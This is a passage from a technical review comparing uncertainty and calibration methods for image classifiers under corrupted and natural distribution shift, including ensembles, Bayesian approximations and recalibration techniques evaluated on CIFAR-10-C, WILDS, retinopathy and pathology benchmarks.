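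Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better only because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, and neither accuracy nor calibration improved on medium and strong corruptions. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain from ensembling.

The ensembles do well partly because they are accurate. They have the best Brier scores at every quartile on both datasets, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The Brier score and ECE can rank methods differently. On ImageNet, dropout's median ECE is less than half that of the ordinary network (0.043 against 0.102), but its median Brier score is worse (0.754 against 0.733). On a table of online-advertising data with randomly scrambled categories, the ensemble again has the best median Brier score, but its median ECE is slightly higher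 than an ordinary network's (0.100 against 0.097).

The ranking of methods differs somewhat even between the two corruption suites. For the six methods with results on both datasets, the median ECEs have a rank correlation of 0.60. The main difference is in last-layer dropout, which is the worst of the six on CIFAR-10 and third best on ImageNet. A correlation well below 1 between corrupted and natural images would therefore not be enough to show that the synthetic corruptions caused the mismatch.

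The study's largest reversal in ranking was on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or slid them sideways, and tested LeNet, a small, older network. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but on strongly shifted ones it had a much better Brier score than any other method, including the ensemble. Variational inference was less confident in general and made fewer highly confident mistakes.

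This reversal is between two synthetic tests, so it can't show that rankings on corruptions are a poor guide to rankings on natural shifts. It also isn't a controlled comparison, because the networks and the method both differ between the datasets. To get variational inference to work on CIFAR-10, the researchers made only one layer in each block of the network variational and removed batch normalisation. They found it hard to get it working on ImageNet at all.

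### Retinal photographs from the United States and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained 50-layer networks on 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States to recognise cases serious enough to need a specialist. They tested the networks on 42,670 more American photographs and on 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs come from a different patient population and different cameras, and contain more noise and visual artefacts.

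The benchmark includes an ordinary network, dropout and four kinds of variational inference:

- *Mean-field* inference gives each weight its own independent bell curve.
- *Radial* inference draws the weights differently, to make training less noisy.
- *Rank-1* inference randomises only a small set of multipliers in each layer.
- *Function-space* inference puts the distribution on the network's outputs instead of its weights.

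Band and colleagues trained each method six times and also built ensembles of three from the trained networks. They tuned all the settings on American photographs. The ECEs of the ensembles were as follows, with ranks in brackets and tied methods sharing their average rank:

| Ensemble of | ECE, American photographs | ECE, Indian photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout networks | 0.02 (1) | 0.09 (5) |
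| Function-space variational networks | 0.03 (2) | 0.07 (3) |
| Rank-1 variational networks | 0.05 (3) | 0.06 (1.5) |
| Ordinary networks (deep ensemble) | 0.06 (5) | 0.08 (4) |
| Mean-field variational networks | 0.06 (5) | 0.06 (1.5) |
| Radial variational networks | 0.06 (5) | 0.10 (6) |

The dropout ensemble falls from first place to fifth, while the mean-field ensemble rises from a tie for last to a tie for first. Because of the ties, the shortcut formula for Spearman's correlation doesn't apply exactly. The general form correlates the ranks themselves. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* be the two ranks of ensemble *i*, each with a mean of 3.5:

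$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - 3.5)(b_i - 3.5)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - 3.5)^2 \,\sum_i (b_i - 3.5)^2}} = \frac{-0.5}{\sqrt{15.5 \times 17}} \approx -0.03$$

The order of the methods on American photographs thus gives no information about their order on Indian ones. The published ECEs have only two decimals, which leaves some methods tied. Depending on how more decimals broke the ties, the correlation would lie between −0.37 and 0.26. With six methods, chance often produces values in that range, so a moderate underlying relationship remains possible.

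This comparison is between in-distribution images and naturally shifted ones. Band and colleagues did not test on corrupted images, so the result doesn't show whether a corruption suite would have ranked the ensembles correctly.

The three best-known ensembles are almost equally accurate on the Indian photographs, at 87.6% for dropout, 87.5% for the deep ensemble and 87.0% for mean-field inference, so the differences in their ECEs there must come mainly from their confidence. The dropout ensemble's ECE also rose by more than its loss of accuracy can explain. Its accuracy fell by four points, from 91.6%. If its mean confidence had stayed the same, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy would be about 0.06 at most, but its ECE is 0.09. Either its confidence rose on the unfamiliar photographs, or it became overconfident on some of them and underconfident on others.

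### Two things that also reorder the retinopathy methods

The choice of validation data can also reorder the methods, so the change of country may not explain the new order. Band and colleagues repeated the tuning, using 733 labelled Indian photographs to choose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate. They still trained only on American photographs. On the same Indian test set, the radial ensemble went from the worst ECE (0.10) to the best (0.03), and the deep ensemble became the worst (0.09). The rankings on the Indian photographs before and after retuning have a rank correlation of −0.43, so either ranking is weak evidence of how the methods compare in general.

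The ranking also depends on the kind of natural shift. In another task, Band and colleagues trained networks without any severe cases and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe disease. The dropout ensemble was again best calibrated on familiar photographs, with an ECE of 0.01, and this time it stayed best on the shifted ones, at 0.03. The deep ensemble's ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.15. Across the six ensembles, the rank correlation between familiar and severe cases is 0.79. Every patient in the severe set is sick, so the ECE there covers only one of the two classes, which may explain part of the contrast with the Indian result.

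### Why good calibration did not give good referrals

Band and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which some cases are referred to a doctor. They scored the remaining cases partly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), given here in per cent. AUC is the chance that the model assigns a randomly chosen sick patient a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

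| Method | ECE, Indian | AUC with 70% referred, American | AUC with 70% referred, Indian | Accuracy with none referred, Indian | Accuracy with 70% referred, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 95.0 | 67.4 | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.09 | 97.7 | 62.3 | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Mean-field, single network | 0.13 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 0.06 | 89.2 | 94.2 | 87.0% | 94.0% |

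On the Indian photographs, a single mean-field network has a worse ECE than the deep ensemble but a far better AUC after referral. Referral uses only the order of the confidence values, not their size. If the mean-field network is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence is about 0.97 at an accuracy of 84%. But it tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so referring 70% of cases cuts its error rate from 15.9% to 7.3%. The deep ensemble's error rate falls only from 12.5% to 9.9%. The dropout ensemble gains almost nothing from referral, so choosing the cases at random would have worked about as well.

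The AUC can be much lower than the accuracy because it gives equal weight to the two classes, however few patients one of them has. Confident mistakes on a few patients can therefore greatly lower the AUC while hardly affecting ECE. Suppose a classifier keeps 100 cases, 90 sick and 10 healthy. It gives all the sick patients a 0.99 probability of disease, four healthy patients 0.01 and the other six healthy patients 0.99. It is right in 94 cases and its confidence is always 0.99, so its ECE is 0.05. But it can't separate six of the ten healthy patients from the sick ones, so its AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70.

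Rankings by selective prediction also reverse more sharply than rankings by calibration. Across the six ensembles, AUC after 70% referral has a rank correlation of −0.60 between American and Indian photographs. The dropout ensemble is best on the American photographs, while the mean-field ensemble is worst on those and best on the Indian ones.

Label shift doesn't seem to be the main cause. Band and colleagues resampled the Indian photographs to match the American proportions of each disease grade. Selective prediction improved slightly and the order of methods hardly changed.

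The width of the blur used to prepare the images had a larger effect. Before training and testing, the researchers used this blur to subtract the local average colour from each photograph. When they widened it by half, the deep ensemble's AUC on Indian photographs with 70% referred rose from 67.4 to 82.2, while the dropout ensemble's fell from 62.3 to 58.3. On American photographs, the same change lowered the deep ensemble's AUC from 95.0 to 93.8, so tuning the deep ensemble on those alone would have favoured the narrower blur, which did worse in India.

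### Ensembling on wildlife, satellite and cell images

In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on CIFAR-10-C and three image-classification tasks from WILDS. For the WILDS tasks, they fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and built ensembles of five. They tested each method both alone and as an ensemble, so readers can separate the effect of ensembling from the effect of the method.

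Besides ordinary networks, dropout and mean-field variational inference, they included these:

- SWAG saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, fits a bell curve to them, and averages predictions over draws from it.
- The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a network that has finished training.
- iVON is a form of mean-field variational inference with a different optimiser, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

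These are single-mode methods, meaning that each explores only the neighbourhood of one solution. An ensemble combines several solutions, which may be far apart.

On the WILDS image tasks, ensembles were more accurate and usually better calibrated than single-mode methods. Seligmann and colleagues caution that ensembles are typically "only less confident". Mean confidence is accuracy minus signed ECE, so we can use their tables to calculate how much of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy and how much from lower confidence. The next table compares one ordinary network with a deep ensemble on shifted images.

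| Test images | One network: accuracy | One network: mean confidence | Ensemble: accuracy | Ensemble: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.708 | 0.848 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| FMoW | 0.518 | 0.871 | 0.569 | 0.697 |
| RxRx1 | 0.083 | 0.345 | 0.122 | 0.183 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 0.689 | 0.906 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

Ensembling raised accuracy by four or five points on all four tests and lowered mean confidence by 8 to 17 points. Lower confidence accounts for 65% to 81% of the reduction in overconfidence. The effect is similar on corrupted and natural images, which is the best evidence in these studies that some property of ensembles carries over from one to the other.

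Whether lower confidence improves calibration depends on whether the single network is overconfident to begin with. The table below gives the signed ECE of each single-mode method before the slash and of its ensemble after it. Negative values mean overconfidence.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −0.217 / −0.075 | −0.140 / −0.015 | −0.353 / −0.128 |
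| Dropout | −0.141 / −0.069 | −0.138 / −0.008 | −0.349 / −0.122 |
| SWAG | −0.012 / +0.082 | −0.117 / −0.033 | −0.327 / −0.124 |
| Laplace | −0.203 / −0.072 | −0.052 / +0.046 | −0.449 / +0.020 |
| Mean-field | −0.268 / −0.114 | −0.093 / −0.012 | −0.293 / −0.102 |
| iVON | −0.086 / 0.000 | −0.084 / +0.011 | −0.348 / −0.112 |

Ensembling SWAG raises its signed ECE in every cell, shifting it toward underconfidence. On CIFAR-10-C, SWAG alone is almost calibrated, so ensembling makes it underconfident. The same happens on the clean images and at severities 1 and 3, where the ensemble's ECE is between 0.099 and 0.117. Someone who looked only at CIFAR-10-C would advise against ensembling SWAG. On iWildCam and FMoW, SWAG alone is badly overconfident and ensembling cuts its ECE by more than half, so the advice reverses.

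The published iWildCam table seems to contain an error. Most of the ensembles' in-distribution figures are nearly identical to their figures on shifted images. For example, the deep ensemble has an accuracy of 0.752 on both, while a single ordinary network has 0.813 in-distribution. The ensembles' in-distribution results on iWildCam are therefore better left out of any comparison.

### Among single-mode methods, the order changes

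Laplace is the best calibrated single-mode method on iWildCam, with an ECE of 0.053 against 0.140 for an ordinary network. On FMoW it is the worst calibrated method in the table, overconfident by 0.449, and its accuracy is only 37%. It is also overconfident on RxRx1, where its accuracy is 1%. The ranking of SWAG and mean-field inference reverses between corrupted and natural images. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, SWAG has an ECE of 0.018 and mean-field has 0.268. Mean-field is better calibrated than SWAG on iWildCam (0.097 against 0.117) and FMoW (0.293 against 0.327).

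Results on RxRx1 show why ECE alone isn't enough to rank these methods. iVON has learned almost nothing on this dataset of 1,139 classes, yet its ECE is only 0.009 because its accuracy (0.3%) and mean confidence (about 1.2%) are both close to zero. An ordinary network has an ECE of 0.262 but is right 8% of the time.

Rank correlations show how large these changes are. The following table ranks the six single-mode methods and, separately, their six ensembles by unsigned ECE. The last two columns repeat the calculation without Laplace, whose failure on FMoW may come from how the researchers applied it.

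| Pair of tests | Single-mode methods | Ensembles | Single-mode, without Laplace | Ensembles, without Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (severity 5) and iWildCam | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10-C (severity 5) and FMoW | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| iWildCam and FMoW | −0.03 | −0.17 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Ranking all twelve single-mode methods and ensembles together raises the correlation with CIFAR-10-C to 0.46 for iWildCam and 0.54 for FMoW. Most of that agreement reflects the advantage of ensembles over single-mode methods. Within each group, the order on CIFAR-10-C barely predicts the order on either WILDS task. Using severity 3 instead changes little, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.32.

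With Laplace included, the rankings on the two natural shifts also differ from each other. Without it, they are fairly similar, and the CIFAR-10-C ranking still differs from both. This difference can't be attributed to the corruptions alone, because the training also differed. Seligmann and colleagues trained 20-layer networks from scratch on CIFAR-10-C, but fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network on iWildCam and a pretrained 121-layer one on FMoW. On these two WILDS tasks, they also applied mean-field inference and iVON only to the last layer. This shared procedure may be why the two natural-shift rankings are similar without Laplace. Small differences in ECE also add noise to the rankings. On FMoW, the ordinary network, dropout and iVON have ECEs within 0.005 of one another.

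Seligmann and colleagues scored the same FMoW networks on all regions together and on the region where each is least accurate. The deep ensemble's ECE rises from 0.128 overall to 0.271 in its worst region, and an ordinary network's rises from 0.353 to 0.526. The ranking of the six single-mode methods is the same in both cases, and so is the ranking of the six ensembles. Some agreement is expected because the regional images are a subset of the full test set, but a ranking can evidently hold on much harder natural images when the networks stay the same.

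### Opposite results for Laplace on the same satellite images

Laplace did much better in an earlier study. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, promoted it as a cheap way to get uncertainty from a network that someone has already trained. The method starts from the trained weights *θ*\* and measures how steeply the training loss *L* curves around them. It then treats the weights as a bell curve centred on *θ*\* whose covariance is the inverse of that curvature:

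$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta^*, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \left(\nabla^2_\theta L(\theta^*)\right)^{-1}$$

Where the loss is flat, many values of a weight fit the training data about equally well, so the bell curve is wide and predictions become less confident. The version of the method that needs the least computation covers only the last layer and takes barely more computation than a single network.

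Daxberger and colleagues found that Laplace was clearly better calibrated than an ordinary network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and competitive with a deep ensemble. The variant that did best under corruption was slightly worse calibrated on uncorrupted images. They also tested the method on five WILDS datasets. Two of these, FMoW and Camelyon17, are image-classification tasks, although batch normalisation accounts for much of the shift's effect on Camelyon17. Laplace was again much better calibrated than an ordinary network, and competitive with deep ensembles and temperature scaling, particularly on shifted data, so the broad conclusion from corrupted images held on natural shifts in this study.

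Two years later, Seligmann and colleagues found the opposite result on FMoW with a network of the same design. They suggest that the starting networks explain the difference, because Daxberger and colleagues used the trained models that the makers of WILDS had published.

Another possible explanation is the way predictions are made. Daxberger and colleagues recommend a formula that approximates the average over the bell curve, and warn that averaging over random draws can work poorly with the usual shortcuts for computing the curvature. Seligmann and colleagues used random draws, normally ten per prediction. On RxRx1, going from 10 draws to 100 raised Laplace's accuracy from 1.0% to 6.1% and cut its ECE from 0.099 to 0.037. Using 100 draws made no difference on FMoW, so too few draws can't be the whole explanation there.

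The two studies also differ in their corruption results for Laplace. On CIFAR-10-C, Seligmann and colleagues found it hardly better than an ordinary network, with an ECE of 0.203 against 0.217 at severity 5. Within each study, Laplace performs similarly on FMoW and corrupted CIFAR-10. Combining the favourable corruption result from 2021 with the unfavourable FMoW result from 2023 would wrongly suggest that its performance on corruptions fails to carry over to natural shifts.

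### Pathology slides and the Shifts challenge

Two studies of microscope slides favour ensembles under natural shift. In *Can You Trust Predictive Uncertainty Under Real Dataset Shifts in Digital Pathology?* (2020), Thagaard and colleagues found deep ensembles more robust than the other methods, in both accuracy and calibration, at detecting cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. In *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift and Label Noise* (2023), Mehrtens and colleagues compared ensembles, dropout, variational inference and averaging predictions over altered copies of each image. Ensembles generally gave better uncertainty estimates, while the other methods brought no systematic gain. The study focused mainly on selective prediction, so it is weaker evidence about calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues also found in 2025 that ensembles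 improve calibration under natural shift.

The Shifts challenge is of limited use for this question because none of its five tasks is to classify whole images. The original three were to predict weather from tables, translate text, and predict vehicles' paths from overhead maps of the traffic scene. A second version, Shifts 2.0, added tasks to predict ships' power consumption, again from tables, and to mark multiple sclerosis lesions point by point in brain scans. The main score is the area under a retention curve, not ECE, so an ensemble that wins may still be badly calibrated.

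### Which reversals are controlled

The table shows which of the main reversals in these studies are controlled.

| Reversal | Test images | Same trained networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout beats SWAG (ECE 0.011 against 0.047), then loses to it (0.141 against 0.018) | CIFAR-10-C at severity 1, then severity 5 | Yes |
| Dropout ensemble beats mean-field ensemble (0.02 against 0.06), then loses to it (0.09 against 0.06) | American, then Indian retinal photographs | Yes |
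| SWAG beats mean-field inference (0.018 against 0.268), then loses to it (0.117 against 0.097) | CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, then iWildCam | No |
| Variational inference beats the ensemble on Brier score, then loses to it | Shifted MNIST digits, then corrupted CIFAR-10 | No |
| Laplace beats an ordinary network, then loses to it | FMoW in two different studies | No |

One of the two controlled reversals is between mild and severe corruptions, and the other is between ordinary photographs and a natural shift. They show that rankings of these methods can change when only the test images change, both within a corruption suite and under natural shift. Neither compares corrupted with natural images, and the reversal that does, between SWAG and mean-field inference, also involves a change of network, training and method.

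The retinopathy benchmark would be a good place to fill this gap because Band and colleagues released their code and trained models. A researcher could apply noise, blur and brightness changes to the American test photographs, rank the same ensembles on them by ECE, and compare that ranking with the one on Indian photographs. The researcher would have to apply the corruptions before the step that subtracts the local average colour, since corruptions in a clinic would also occur before it. That step would remove much of any overall change in brightness, so some standard corruptions might not test the models at all.

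## Recalibration methods designed for shift: gains on corruptions and on natural data

Ordinary temperature scaling fits its constant on in-distribution images, where the network makes fewer mistakes, so it usually leaves confidence too high under shift. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several recalibration methods to fix this and tested them mainly on corruption suites. Most of these methods also help on natural images, though often only slightly. In the largest independent test, temperature scaling with a small change worked as well as a method built for shift.

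### Fitting the calibrator on noisy images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, keep the usual calibrators and change the images they fit them on. They add Gaussian noise to the validation images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy rises in equal steps from chance to its normal level. With *C* classes and a normal accuracy of acc<sub>max</sub>, the target accuracies are

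$$A_i = \frac{1}{C} + \frac{i-1}{9}\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\max} - \frac{1}{C}\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 10$$

For a ten-class network with an accuracy of 0.91, the target accuracies are 0.10, 0.19 and so on up to 0.91. A search routine finds the amount of noise that produces each one. The researchers then pool the ten noisy copies, with their labels, and fit the calibrator on all of them.

They tried this with temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, and with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. The CIFAR-10 tests used rotation, shear, zoom and similar changes. The ImageNet tests used the standard corruptions, some of which closely resemble Gaussian noise. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over four CIFAR-10 networks and seven ImageNet networks.

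| Test images | No recalibration | Temperature scaling, clean images | Temperature scaling, noisy images | Isotonic regression, clean images | Isotonic regression, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, geometric changes | 22.3 | 15.9 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 11.3 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 13.9 | 4.9 |

Isotonic regression gains most from the noisy images. For temperature scaling on ImageNet, the gain is small and uneven. With noisy images instead of clean ones, VGG19's ECE rises from 4.5 to 9.3, and ResNet-50's barely changes (4.9 to 5.0).

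Tomani and colleagues also used ResNet-50 for their ObjectNet test. Fitting on noisy images improved every calibrator there, including temperature scaling, although they show the result only as a chart. So for this network, fitting on noisy images improved temperature scaling on a natural shift but not on average across the corruptions.

The strength of the shift probably explains this. The noisy images have an average accuracy halfway between normal and chance, so the fitted temperature suits a fairly severe shift and is too high for clean images. On clean ImageNet images, temperature scaling fitted this way was about as badly calibrated as no recalibration. The corruption average includes mild and severe corruptions, so losses on the mild ones can cancel gains on the severe ones. ObjectNet, where ImageNet classifiers lose 40 points of accuracy or more, has only severe shift. Isotonic regression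 largely avoided the problem on clean images, since it can lower some confidences without lowering all of them.

### Matching the new images to a corruption

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, use pixelation instead of noise. They make five pixelated copies of the calibration images, one per severity level, and keep the clean images as a sixth set. Their simpler method, surrogate temperature scaling (STS), fits one temperature on all six sets together.

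Their other method, surrogate adaptive calibration (SAC), fits a separate temperature *T<sub>j</sub>* on each set and lets the new images decide which to use. If *μ<sub>j</sub>* is the network's mean confidence on set *j* and *μ*<sub>new</sub> its mean confidence on the new images, SAC uses the temperature of set

$$i = \arg\min_j \,\bigl|\,\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_j\,\bigr|$$

Suppose mean confidence is 0.80 on clean images and 0.74, 0.70, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.45 on pixelated images of severity 1 to 5. If it is 0.63 on photographs from a new camera, SAC uses the temperature for severity 3. The user needs new images but no labels, and 100 images gave about the same results as the full test set. Like the difference of confidences, SAC assumes that a given fall in confidence means roughly the same thing on corrupted and natural images.

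On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, excluding pixelation and the changes used in training, both methods gave better calibration than ordinary temperature scaling at high severities. STS gave worse calibration at low severities, but SAC did not. Salvador and colleagues also tested the same ImageNet ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2 and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. The table gives ECE in per cent.

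| Test images | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | STS | SAC | CPCS | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, MatchedFrequency | 8.77 | 4.81 | 4.71 | 4.44 | 5.29 | 12.26 |
| ImageNetV2, Threshold0.7 | 4.88 | 2.49 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 3.26 | 4.43 |
| ImageNetV2, TopImages | 3.23 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 5.85 | 1.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.29 | 16.09 | 15.86 | 10.71 | 38.79 | 52.24 |

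On ImageNetV2, ordinary temperature scaling accounts for nearly all of the improvement. STS and SAC differ from it by less than 0.4 points, which is too little to measure reliably with 10,000 images. On the sketches, SAC gains 5.4 points and STS only 0.2. SAC's gain there came from matching the temperature to the new images, since adding pixelated images to the calibration set did almost nothing.

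The last two columns show that gains on corrupted images did not carry over to sketches. CPCS and TransCal train an extra classifier to tell new images from old ones, then fit a temperature with more weight on the old images that most resemble the new. They improved this network's calibration on ImageNet-C at the higher severities. On the sketches they made it far worse, with ECEs of 39% and 52%, compared with 22% without recalibration. Salvador and colleagues attribute failures on corrupted images to poor weights when the extra classifier detects a large gap between old and new images. Poor weights could also explain the results on sketches.

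They also tested networks that had already seen unlabelled images from the new source during training. Office-Home has pictures of everyday objects in four styles. VisDA-2017 has computer-rendered training images and real test photographs. These are averages of the published ECEs, in per cent, over 12 pairs of styles for Office-Home and six training methods for VisDA-2017:

| Method | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
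|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 14.0 | 22.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 13.9 | 23.0 |
| STS | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| SAC | 14.3 | 17.2 |
| TransCal | 11.3 | 27.2 |

STS now does better than SAC, the opposite of the result on sketches. On four of the 12 Office-Home pairs, SAC has exactly the same ECE as temperature scaling, which suggests that it picked the clean set. The networks must have been about as confident on the new style as on the old one, even though their ECE was 28% on one of those pairs. SAC can't detect a shift that leaves confidence high. Training on unlabelled images from the new source may make high confidence on those images more likely, because the network learns to treat them like familiar ones.

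### Setting a temperature for each picture

Energy-based scaling (EBS), which Mijoo Kim and Junseok Kwon published in 2024, gives each picture its own temperature. It starts from the energy of the logits *z*:

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 have an energy of −4.17. Adding 10 to each changes the energy to −14.17 but leaves the softmax probabilities the same, so the energy contains information that the probabilities lack.

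The user then fits two bell curves. *P*<sub>1</sub> describes the energies of validation pictures that the network classifies correctly. *P*<sub>2</sub> describes the energies of those it gets wrong, together with pictures that have nothing to do with the task. If *T*<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary temperature, the new one is

$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z))$$

Suppose *T*<sub>0</sub> is 1.5, *θ*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and *θ*<sub>2</sub> is 2. A picture whose energy is typical of correct answers, with *P*<sub>1</sub> = 0.30 and *P*<sub>2</sub> = 0.05, gets a temperature of 1.30. A picture whose energy is typical of errors, with *P*<sub>1</sub> = 0.02 and *P*<sub>2</sub> = 0.25, gets 1.98. If the logits of both pictures are spaced like 4, 2 and 1, their confidences are 0.76 and 0.63. Ordinary temperature scaling would give both pictures the same confidence.

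The user chooses *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> to minimise the squared error between the probabilities and the labels. The unrelated pictures are labelled 0 for every class. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the error on these pictures is lowest when the calibrator spreads the probability evenly across the classes.

Density-aware calibration (DAC), published in 2023 by Christian Tomani and others, adjusts the temperature using distance instead of energy. At several layers of the network, it measures how far a picture's features lie from their nearest neighbours among familiar pictures. It works on top of another calibrator, such as temperature scaling or EBS. Roschewitz and colleagues report that Kim and Kwon found EBS better than a wide range of other calibrators on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and that it did best when combined with DAC.

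### An independent test on eight natural shifts

In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues tested both methods on natural shifts. They had no method of their own to promote. Their eight tasks cover photographs, medical images and drawings:

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 classes | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups |
| Entity30 | 30 classes | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups |
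| DomainNet | 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches, quick drawings |
| iWildCam | 182 classes, mostly animals | Some camera locations | New locations |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or not | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| EMBED | Breast density, four grades | One mammography scanner | Five other scanners and one other image type |
| Chest X-rays | Disease or no finding | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
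| Retinal photographs | Retinopathy, five grades | EyePACS collection | Messidor and Aptos collections |

For each dataset, they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four large pretrained models, plus a fifth for the four medical datasets. They repeated this with five training losses, which produced 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones. The total of 420 suggests that they trained each configuration only once.

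The five losses were:

- Cross-entropy, the ordinary loss.
- Label smoothing, which moves 5% of the target probability from the correct class to an even spread over all classes. With five classes, the target for the correct class becomes 0.96 instead of 1, and the others become 0.01.
- Entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probability more evenly.
- Focal loss, which gives less weight to pictures that the network already classifies with high probability.
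- Label smoothing and entropy regularisation together.

They combined these losses with ten post-hoc calibrators, including temperature scaling, two forms of isotonic regression and EBS. They used the same smoothing and regularisation strengths on all datasets, because a real user can't tune them on shifted images in advance.

### What the texture images changed

EBS differs from ordinary temperature scaling in two ways: it sets a separate temperature for each picture, and it uses extra pictures when fitting. Comparing the two methods doesn't show which difference matters. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations, taking the extra pictures from a collection of photographed textures:

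| | Without texture images | With texture images |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all pictures | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with textures |
| Temperature set by energy | EBS without textures | EBS |

To use textures in temperature scaling, they label each texture image with an equal probability of 1/*C* for every class. They then choose the temperature that minimises the total loss over both kinds of image:

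$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \left[\, -\sum_{\text{task images}} \log p_y(T) \;-\; \sum_{\text{textures}} \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log p_k(T) \right]$$

Here *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability of the correct class. A texture image with logits 4, 2 and 1 adds a loss of 1.84 at a temperature of 1 and 1.30 at a temperature of 2. Its loss keeps falling towards 1.10 as the temperature rises, because a very high temperature makes all classes nearly equally likely. Texture images therefore always raise the temperature, and the task images stop it from rising too far.

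Calibrators fitted with textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight datasets, whichever loss was used to train the network. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent and at least as good as EBS. A significance test found a difference between calibrators with and without textures, but none among those with textures. The test compared dozens of combinations at once, so it could have missed a small advantage for EBS.

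So the advantage of EBS over ordinary temperature scaling does carry over to natural shifts, but most of it comes from the texture images, which any calibrator can use, and little from the energy formula. It is still unknown whether the texture images also explain most of the original gains on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, because Roschewitz and colleagues ran their comparison only on natural shifts.

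The textures don't need to resemble the task's images, since they helped on mammograms and microscope slides as well as on ordinary photographs. The best number of textures varied by dataset, but for most methods, about one for every ten calibration images gave a good balance between calibration on shifted data and on in-distribution data.

Temperature scaling with textures uses the same temperature for familiar and unfamiliar images, so it must work by lowering confidence on all of them. This also explains why Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrators with textures sometimes had a much higher ECE on in-distribution images. Temperature scaling fitted on noisy images had the same drawback.

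The results for training losses also fit this explanation. Without post-hoc calibration, label smoothing and entropy regularisation together gave the lowest shifted ECE on seven of the eight datasets. On Living17 and Entity30, it was about half that of cross-entropy. These uncalibrated networks did not differ significantly from networks calibrated with textures. With post-hoc calibration, the choice of training loss hardly mattered.

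DAC helped less reliably on natural data than on corruptions. It helped substantially on EMBED's mammograms but did little on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays. On Camelyon17, it made EBS and one form of isotonic regression worse. A hospital couldn't have predicted from CIFAR-10-C how DAC would perform on its own images.

### Ensembles need different treatment

The advice to use textures reverses for ensembles. When Roschewitz and colleagues combined three networks at a time, textures often made calibration worse under shift, especially on EMBED, Camelyon17 and the retinal photographs. Textures harmed in-distribution calibration even more. A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence, so a higher temperature pushes it too low.

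The order of averaging and temperature scaling also matters. Suppose three calibrated networks classify a slide, two giving a 0.8 probability of tumour and the third giving 0.2. Their average is 0.6, so the ensemble is less confident than any of its members. Temperature scaling after averaging can raise that confidence again, because it fits the ensemble to in-distribution images. Scaling each member before averaging preserves the lower confidence.

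The results match this account. Calibrating each member before averaging always gave a lower ECE under shift than calibrating the ensemble afterwards. On in-distribution images, calibrating afterwards was better on five of the eight datasets.

These findings also held for fine-tuned models. For single fine-tuned networks, temperature scaling with textures had the best average of shifted and in-distribution calibration on six of the eight datasets.

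### A training method tested on corruptions and WILDS

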